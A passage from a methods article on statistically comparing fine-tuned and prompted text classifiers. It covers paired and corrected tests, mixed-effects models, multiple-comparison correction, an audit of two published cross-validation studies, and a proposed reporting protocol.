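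Comparisons of ridge regressions, which shrink coefficients without setting them to zero, however, remained stable in the simulations. Bayle, Janson and Mackey make no claim about other algorithms, so the proof doesn't show that comparisons of fine-tuned models fail. Caution is still reasonable when the two procedures are nearly identical, such as one pretrained model fine-tuned with two learning rates. If almost all their disagreements come from borderline texts, σ² is close to zero, but changing one training text can still alter many predictions.

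They also offer an interval for the difference that needs only a valid interval for each model. The researcher calculates a 97.5% interval for each score. Subtracting the second model's upper limit from the first's lower limit gives the bottom of the new interval, and subtracting the second's lower limit from the first's upper limit gives the top. For the invented study, the intervals are 81.0 ± 3.6 and 79.0 ± 3.7, so the lead lies between −5.3 and 9.3 points. This is almost three times as wide as McNemar's interval because it loses the benefit of pairing. It also requires each model to be stable, which is doubtful for fine-tuning on 480 documents. It is most useful for checking large differences, for which even an interval this wide can exclude zero.

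### Modelling texts and runs together

A mixed-effects model can handle several sources of variation in one analysis. It is a regression that estimates fixed effects, such as the difference between two models, together with random effects for groups of related results. For a study with several runs per fold, a suitable model for the chance that run *r* labels text *i* correctly is

$$\log\frac{p_{ir}}{1-p_{ir}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 A_r + u_i + v_i A_r + w_r$$

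*A*_r is 1 if run *r* used Model A and 0 if it used Model B. The random effect *u*_i describes how easy text *i* is, *v*_i how well it suits Model A in particular, and *w*_r how good the run is. The researcher tests whether β₁, Model A's average advantage, differs from zero. If one run fails, *w*_r accounts for the failure, so the run's wrong answers don't each count as separate evidence. Further terms can represent authors or annotators.

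Benito-Santos, Ghajari and Fresno (2025), in *Robust Estimation of Population-Level Effects in Repeated-Measures NLP Experimental Designs*, used a mixed-effects model to study whether encoders detect sexism better in English than in Spanish. They fine-tuned nine versions of BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT on a dataset of 10,034 tweets, with three tasks and two ways of scoring. They analysed the models pretrained on one language separately from the multilingual ones, and fitted one regression to all 36 scores in each analysis. A separate t-test for each of the six combinations of task and scoring would have had only two degrees of freedom, and the chance of at least one false positive across the six tests would have been about 27%.

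In *Towards Robust Comparisons of NLP Models*, Sanchez Carmona, Jiang and Dong (2025) report using mixed-effects models to separate variation between models, datasets and fine-tuning settings in a large set of biomedical tests. Their random effects stand for pretrained models grouped by architecture, not for folds, seeds or texts, so the study supports conclusions about a population of models.

In a small cross-validation study, ten runs are too few for the method to estimate the variation between runs well, and the usual random effects can't recover the chance error that all folds share. The method becomes worthwhile with around 25 runs per model, or when several texts share an author.

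### Several models, or one that was never trained

Comparing five models with one another takes ten tests. If the models were all equally good and the tests independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 40%. Holm's method limits this chance to 5%. The researcher sorts the ten p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Holm's method always finds at least as many significant differences as the Bonferroni correction. When Alderete and colleagues corrected 13 of their comparisons, one difference of 2.73 points was significant under Holm's method but not under Bonferroni's.

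A researcher who only wants to know whether each of four new models beats an existing one needs four tests, instead of the ten needed to compare every pair. Testing only the top two models after seeing the scores doesn't avoid the multiple comparisons problem, because the researcher picked the pair using the same data and the top model ranked first partly by luck. It is better to report all the models whose scores aren't significantly different from the best one's.

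Tests on one dataset support conclusions only about texts of that kind. For two to five datasets, Zeng and colleagues recommend running a valid test on each and checking whether the results agree. With more than five, researchers can apply the Wilcoxon test to the differences between the two models' scores on each dataset, since the datasets, unlike folds, are independent. The test has low power with fewer than ten datasets.

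A prompted model that was never trained on the task has no folds or training seed. It can label all 600 documents once, and the researcher can pair its answers with the fine-tuned model's out-of-fold predictions. McNemar's test then works as before, with the same weakness if one of the fine-tuning runs fails. The prompted model's answers vary only with the wording of the prompt and, if the model samples its answers, with the sampling. One set of deterministic answers is enough for a claim about one fixed prompt, but for a claim about prompting in general, the researcher should write several prompts without looking at the test labels and treat them like separate runs.

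The wording of a prompt can add a lot of uncertainty. Alderete and colleagues compared their encoder with a prompted eight-billion-parameter model that always gave its most likely answer. The fully fine-tuned encoder led by 7.8 points, but the 95% interval ran from 3.5 to 12.1 because it allowed for differences between prompt templates. Three other fine-tuned models led by 1.2 to 5.8 points, too little for the study to detect reliably. On a separate collection of adversarial prompts, the prompted model beat every fine-tuned one by 8 to 23 points, a reversal that a test on the original data could not have predicted.

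## What published comparisons leave out and what they should report

A paired test needs both models' results on the same folds or documents, which a table of means doesn't contain. Two papers from 2026 show how much a reader can still work out from an ordinary table. Both compare fine-tuned models on a few hundred texts using five-fold cross-validation, report a standard deviation across folds, and identify one model as the best.

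### Two comparisons with five folds

Yahyaoui, Dergaa and colleagues (2026), in *Transformer-Based Clinical Annotation of Lung Cancer Reports*, fine-tuned five encoders to find passages about the patient's clinical background, the imaging technique and the cancer stage in French CT reports from a Tunisian hospital. Annotators had marked 3,663 such passages in 200 reports. In cross-validation, a multilingual version of BERT came first with an F1 of 0.843 ± 0.005, and DR-BERT, a model pretrained on French biomedical text, came second with 0.832 ± 0.010. On a held-out test set, DR-BERT scored higher, with 0.824 to multilingual BERT's 0.816.

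Yahyaoui and colleagues conclude that biomedical pretraining in the target language is a key driver of performance on new reports. Their results give little support for this. DR-BERT's test lead of 0.8 points is smaller than the 1.1 points by which it trailed in cross-validation. They also point out that DR-BERT's score dropped less from cross-validation to the test than multilingual BERT's did, but the score of CamemBERT, a French model without biomedical pretraining, dropped even less.

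*Contextual Semantic Pattern Recognition for Mental Health Monitoring Using ClinicalBERT Transformers* (Sun, 2026) used 500 synthetic patient records from Kaggle. A program turned each record into a short text, and ClinicalBERT, an encoder pretrained on hospital notes, predicted whether the patient had improved, stayed the same or deteriorated. Its cross-validated accuracy was 89.9 ± 0.8%, the highest of eight models, followed by a plain neural network at 87.8 ± 0.9%. Sun takes the small standard deviation as a sign that ClinicalBERT performs consistently on different subsets of the data.

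| | Tunisian lung-cancer study | ClinicalBERT study |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 42 throughout | 42 for an 80/20 split and four of the rival models; none given for ClinicalBERT's five folds |
| Partitions | One into five folds, plus a held-out test set | One into five folds, plus the 80/20 split |
| Tuning | Same settings for all models, but the abstract and the methods section give different ones | Four learning rates for ClinicalBERT; no search described for its rivals |
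| Meaning of ± | Standard deviation across folds | Standard deviation across folds |
| Missing | What the groups were; source of the validation texts; size and source of the test set | Which data decided the learning rate; which paired test produced the p-values |

Both papers define their ± figures, which many tables don't, but their reporting has gaps at steps that can inflate a score. Yahyaoui and colleagues call their folds "stratified" in some places and say they used GroupKFold in others, without saying what the groups were. Grouping by sentence, unlike grouping by report, could have let the models train on one part of a report and be tested on another. The five folds contain all 3,663 passages, so the test set either came from additional reports or overlapped with the folds.

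In Sun's study, the score of 90.2% on the 80/20 split matches the score from the best of the four learning rates. The paper reports eleven versions of ClinicalBERT, counting those with different input text or a component removed, and the published score belongs to the best one. The sample text in the paper raises a more serious doubt because it ends "with partial clinical improvement", which is close to the outcome the model had to predict. If the actual inputs contained the outcome too, the accuracy is weak evidence of ClinicalBERT's ability to predict it.

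### Reading a table backwards

A reader can set a rough floor under the uncertainty of a published accuracy in three steps:

1. Calculate √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) from the accuracy *p* and the number of texts *n*. This is the standard error from the choice of test texts.
2. Multiply the printed fold standard deviation by 0.67 for five folds or 0.46 for ten. This is Nadeau and Bengio's corrected standard error.
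3. Keep the larger of the two.

For ClinicalBERT, the first step gives 1.3 points and the second 0.5. The 95% interval is therefore at least ±2.6 points, almost three times as wide as the ±0.9 that Sun reports for the main result. This is a minimum because the steps leave out the annotators' habits, any tuning on the test data and any similarity between texts. With only one partition, they also estimate the effect of the seed poorly.

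The same formula shows why a small fold standard deviation isn't evidence of robustness. Even if ClinicalBERT were perfectly stable, with a true accuracy of 89.9% in every fold, chance alone would give the fold scores a standard deviation of about 3.0 points, because each fold has only 100 test records. A standard deviation of 0.8 or less would occur about 1% of the time. A reported value that far below the expected one is probably due to luck or a mistake in the calculation.

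A fold of the Tunisian corpus holds about 733 passages. If missed passages and false alarms occur independently, multilingual BERT's F1 on one fold should have a standard error of about 1.0 point, or 1.3 if F1 is treated like an accuracy. The published standard deviation of 0.5 points is below both estimates of the floor. For all 3,663 passages, the standard error is 0.4 to 0.6 points, and it would rise to between 0.7 and 1.0 if results within a report had a correlation of 0.1.

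A reader can estimate the unreported size of the test set from the paper's error figures. DR-BERT failed to find 17.2% of the test passages, and the paper's error table lists 93 missed passages and another 70 with the wrong boundaries. If that table covers the test set, the set contained about 540 passages, or about 950 if boundary errors count as misses. Either way, the standard error of a test F1 is roughly 1 to 1.5 points, which is more than DR-BERT's lead.

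Simple arithmetic also catches figures that can't all be right. Three checks on Sun's tables find problems:

- An 80/20 split of 500 records leaves 100 for testing, so one record is worth a full point. Two models in the main table have accuracies of 78.4% and 78.6%, which can't both come from single runs on that test set.
- F1 can't exceed the average of precision and recall, and averaging over classes or folds doesn't change this. ClinicalBERT has a precision of 90.5%, a recall of 90.4% and an F1 of 90.6%. Five of the other seven models break the rule too.
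- The standard deviation of the fold differences can't exceed the sum of the two models' standard deviations. ClinicalBERT led a model called TabTransformer by 5.1 points, and the sum is 1.9, so a paired t-test would give a p-value of about 0.005 at most. Sun reports 0.021.

The Wilcoxon test can't explain the third problem, because its p-value can't fall below 0.06 with five folds. The discrepancies may be copying errors, or the scores may be averages over runs that the paper doesn't mention. Determining the cause would require the stored predictions. The F1 scores in the Tunisian study pass the second check.

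### What a table can't reveal about a difference

The floor applies to each model separately. The uncertainty of the lead also depends on how often the two models get the same texts wrong, which a table of means doesn't show. In the invented study, Model A is wrong on 19% of documents and Model B on 21%. Exactly one of them could be right on anywhere from 2% of documents, if A is right wherever B is, to 40%, if they are never wrong together. The standard error of A's two-point lead would then be between 0.6 and 2.6 points, and the p-value between 0.0005 and 0.44. Calculating the actual standard error, 1.3 points, requires the number of documents that only A got right (36) and the number that only B got right (24).

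Fold standard deviations help a little, because the standard deviation of the fold-by-fold differences between two models must lie between the difference and the sum of the models' own standard deviations. For multilingual BERT and DR-BERT, that range is 0.5 to 1.5 points, so the corrected t-test could give a p-value anywhere from 0.03 to 0.34 for multilingual BERT's 1.1-point lead. But Yahyaoui and colleagues provide every model's fold scores in a supplement, so a reader can subtract one model's scores from the other's and run the test on the actual differences.

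A reader can also correct a published p-value by working back to the *t* statistic. Sun reports *p* = 0.041 for ClinicalBERT against the plain neural network. If this came from a paired t-test on five folds, *t* was 2.97. Dividing *t* by 1.5 to account for the overlap between training sets gives 1.98, which raises the p-value to 0.12.

### How common the gaps are

Surveys and audits give a broader picture than two papers can, though each has its own bias. *A Survey on Stability of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (Pecher, Srba and Bielikova, 2024) found 415 papers that deal with randomness when labels are scarce. Of these, 254 (61%) only acknowledge the problem, for instance by averaging several runs into one score, and 161 analyse it or try to reduce it. The search left out papers that never mention randomness, so reporting in the field as a whole is probably worse.

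Bethard classed 48 of 85 papers as using random seeds in a risky way, and Zeng and colleagues found that 97% of the tests they could check treated fold scores as independent.

In *Evolving Stances on Reproducibility*, Thomson, Reiter and colleagues (2025) surveyed 149 people in language processing and machine learning in 2022, and another 149 in 2024. In the second survey, 97% agreed that work in their field should be easy to recreate, but only 9% were happy with how the field deals with the issue. Of the 120 who had tried to recreate someone else's research, 42% said they always or frequently got broadly the same results, compared with 93% of the 82 who had tried to recreate their own. The biggest obstacles with other people's work were obtaining the code, data or models and getting them to run.

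The two surveys give mixed evidence of improvement. When Thomson and colleagues combined the answers into broader measures, attempts at reproduction and awareness of the issue rose significantly, but steps to make one's own work reproducible did not. The share of respondents who comment on reproducibility when reviewing papers fell by about ten points, to 56%, although answers did not change significantly on any single question about views or practice.

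The survey probably makes the field's practices look better than they are. About three quarters of respondents said they always or frequently share code and data, but people who care about reproducibility are more likely to answer such a survey. Thomson and colleagues found one answer that didn't match published work. Of the respondents who had carried out human evaluations, 60% said they usually include one when they report automatic scores, but a review of 115 recent conference papers with an evaluation found that only 21 included a human evaluation.

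### What the checklists ask for

Conferences have tried to improve reporting with checklists that authors fill in at submission. ACL Rolling Review, which handles peer review for the main language processing conferences, asks for the sizes of the data splits, the hyperparameter search and the total computation, including preliminary experiments. It also asks for descriptive statistics such as error bars, and whether a score is a maximum, a mean or a single run. In *REFORMS checklist template*, a list of 32 items for any science that uses machine learning, Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues ask for more detail on several of these points.

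| | ACL checklist | REFORMS |
|---|---|---|
| Target of the claim | Scope of the claims, under limitations | Population the claim is about |
| Folds | Number of examples and details of the splits | The same, plus class counts in each fold |
| Related texts | Independence assumptions, under limitations | How the study handled duplicates and dependent samples |
| Tuning | Search method, best values, data used | Range searched and why, method, and whether the baselines had appropriate tuning |
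| Uncertainty | Error bars or other summary statistics | An estimate, how the researchers calculated it, and why the method is valid |
| Significance tests | No separate item | Assumptions of the test, and why they hold |

Both audited papers could satisfy the ACL question about error bars, because a mean with a fold standard deviation is a descriptive statistic. The REFORMS items on uncertainty and statistical tests would have been harder to satisfy, because anyone who had to justify treating five folds as independent would probably notice that they aren't. But REFORMS also accepts a standard deviation as an estimate of uncertainty, and neither checklist has an item for failed runs, fold assignments or predictions for single texts.

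The machine learning conference NeurIPS has moved in the same direction. Its 2023 checklist asked whether authors had reported error bars, for example over random seeds, and the 2024 version added that they should say which factors of variability the error bars capture. In *Standard error of what now*, Recht (2025) calls the question that preceded both versions reasonable, because it is useful to check whether a result is stable. But Recht sees the 2023 wording as the start of a "statistics creep" that the 2024 version took further. More rules can produce more box-ticking, but the 2024 addition asks for the source of variation that is usually missing from a ± figure, and authors can supply it in one sentence.

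There is some evidence that checklists change what people report. *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) analysed 10,405 responses to an earlier checklist, which the ACL conferences introduced in 2020. More papers then reported summary statistics, settings and validation scores, but the study had no control group, so reporting might have improved anyway. The item on summary statistics asked only for measures such as a mean, variance or error bars, so the increase there may be mostly figures like 81.0 ± 2.5. Thomson and colleagues add that nobody yet knows whether completing the checklists makes results more reproducible.

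### A reporting protocol in two tiers

The protocol below covers what the checklists omit. Its first tier suits an ordinary five-fold cross-validation. The second is for researchers who have the compute for 25 or more runs per model, ideally from five partitions of the data into five folds each.

| | Five runs per model | 25 or more runs per model |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Whether the claim is about fitted models or procedures, the training size and the kind of text | The same |
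| Folds | A file with the fold of every text | A file with the fold of every text in every partition |
| Grouping | The author or source of every text, as a code, and how near-duplicates were handled | The same |
| Seeds | The seed of every run, with a new one each time | The same |
| Failed runs | The rule for calling a run failed, the number of failures, and a mean that includes them | Also the mean without them and an interval for the failure rate |
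| Tuning | Number of configurations tried per model, and the texts that decided between them | Also the configuration chosen in each training set |
| Meaning of ± | "Standard deviation across five folds" | Separate standard deviations across folds and across partition means |
| Difference | The lead with a corrected 95% interval, and how many texts only one model got right | The corrected interval from all splits, and a paired test on each text's average result |
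| Predictions | One row per text and model | One row per text, model and partition |

The target comes first because it determines which other entries matter. For example, a claim about one fitted model requires a test set that wasn't used to choose that model, but it doesn't require training with other seeds.

Researchers should write down the rule for failed runs before they see any scores. Otherwise it is tempting to discard a bad run as failed when it hurts the preferred model but keep it as unlucky when it hurts the other. If they retrain after a failure, they should do so for both models and report it as part of the procedure. The number of runs also limits what they can say about reliability. Five runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 45%, and 25 runs without a failure with a rate of up to 11%.

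Papers should report how many tuning attempts each model received, including abandoned ones. Readers can then see unequal effort, such as four learning rates tried for the proposed model and one for each baseline.

### The protocol filled in

The example below reports the invented study at the first tier, with a few more invented details: two equally common classes, a different author for every document, and settings fixed in advance.

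> The dataset has 600 documents by 600 authors, in two equally common classes, and a search found no near-duplicates. We compare Models A and B as learning procedures, given 480 labelled documents of this kind. We used one stratified partition into five folds, and each run set aside 72 of its 480 documents for early stopping. Model A used seeds 101 to 105, and Model B used 201 to 205. We fixed all settings in advance and tried no others. No run had an accuracy below 55%, our threshold for a failed run. Mean accuracy was 81.0% for Model A and 79.0% for Model B. The standard deviations across folds were 2.5 and 1.9 points and are not error bars. Model A led by 2.0 points (corrected 95% interval −0.6 to 4.6, *p* = 0.10). Model A alone was right on 36 documents, and Model B alone on 24. The results favour Model A but do not exclude a small advantage for Model B. With one run per model on each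 fold, we cannot separate the effects of seeds and documents. The supplement contains the fold assignments and all 1,200 out-of-fold predictions.

A reader could use the prediction file to calculate macro F1 instead of accuracy, repeat the significance tests, or check whether relabelling a few documents would reverse the ranking. None of this would require training a model.

For the second tier, the researcher would report five partitions and 25 seeds per model, and replace the sentence about seeds and documents with one giving the standard deviation of the five partition means. They should also say how many partitions Model A led on. That number shows how much the ranking depends on the division into folds, but not whether it would hold with new documents.

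### Cost, privacy and page limits

The first tier needs no training beyond the cross-validation itself. Most of the work is saving the predictions during the run, and 1,200 rows fit in a file smaller than a photograph. The second tier takes 40 more runs for two models, which may be too many if the models are very large. The researcher can then stay at the first tier and make a narrower claim. ACL Rolling Review accepts "no" as an answer if the authors justify it, and limited compute is a fair justification for missing runs but a poor one for missing fold assignments.

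Privacy is a stronger objection, since a hospital can't publish its patients' reports, but a paired comparison doesn't need the texts. The prediction file can use random identifiers for documents and authors and list its rows in random order. If even the labels are too sensitive, it is enough to publish four counts per fold, which are the numbers of documents that both models, only A, only B and neither model got right. In the invented study, these add up to 450, 36, 24 and 90 over all folds. The 20 fold counts would let a reader repeat both McNemar's test and the corrected t-test. The counts don't show which documents share an author, so if some do, the researcher should run the tests that allow for this and publish the results.

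For the Tunisian study, a file of 200 rows would be enough, one per report, with each model's hits, false alarms and misses. A reader could then calculate pooled F1 and test the difference by swapping the two models' results for whole reports. Yahyaoui and colleagues offer access to the corpus on request, subject to approval by a data governance committee, but the file of counts would let others check the comparison without the corpus. Kapoor and colleagues suggest releasing a synthetic dataset when the real one is confidential. That helps others test the code, but it can't confirm which model did better on the real texts. Even when the data is public, readers need the fold assignments and predictions. Anyone can download Sun's 500 records, but they can't trace the inconsistencies in the tables without that information.

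Page limits are the weakest objection. The specimen takes about 200 words, most of which can go in an appendix. NeurIPS allows nine pages of content in 2026, excluding the checklist and technical appendices. Since EMNLP 2025, the ACL conferences have published each accepted paper's completed checklist as an appendix outside the page limit, according to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025). The main text needs only the lead, its interval and a note under the table defining ±.
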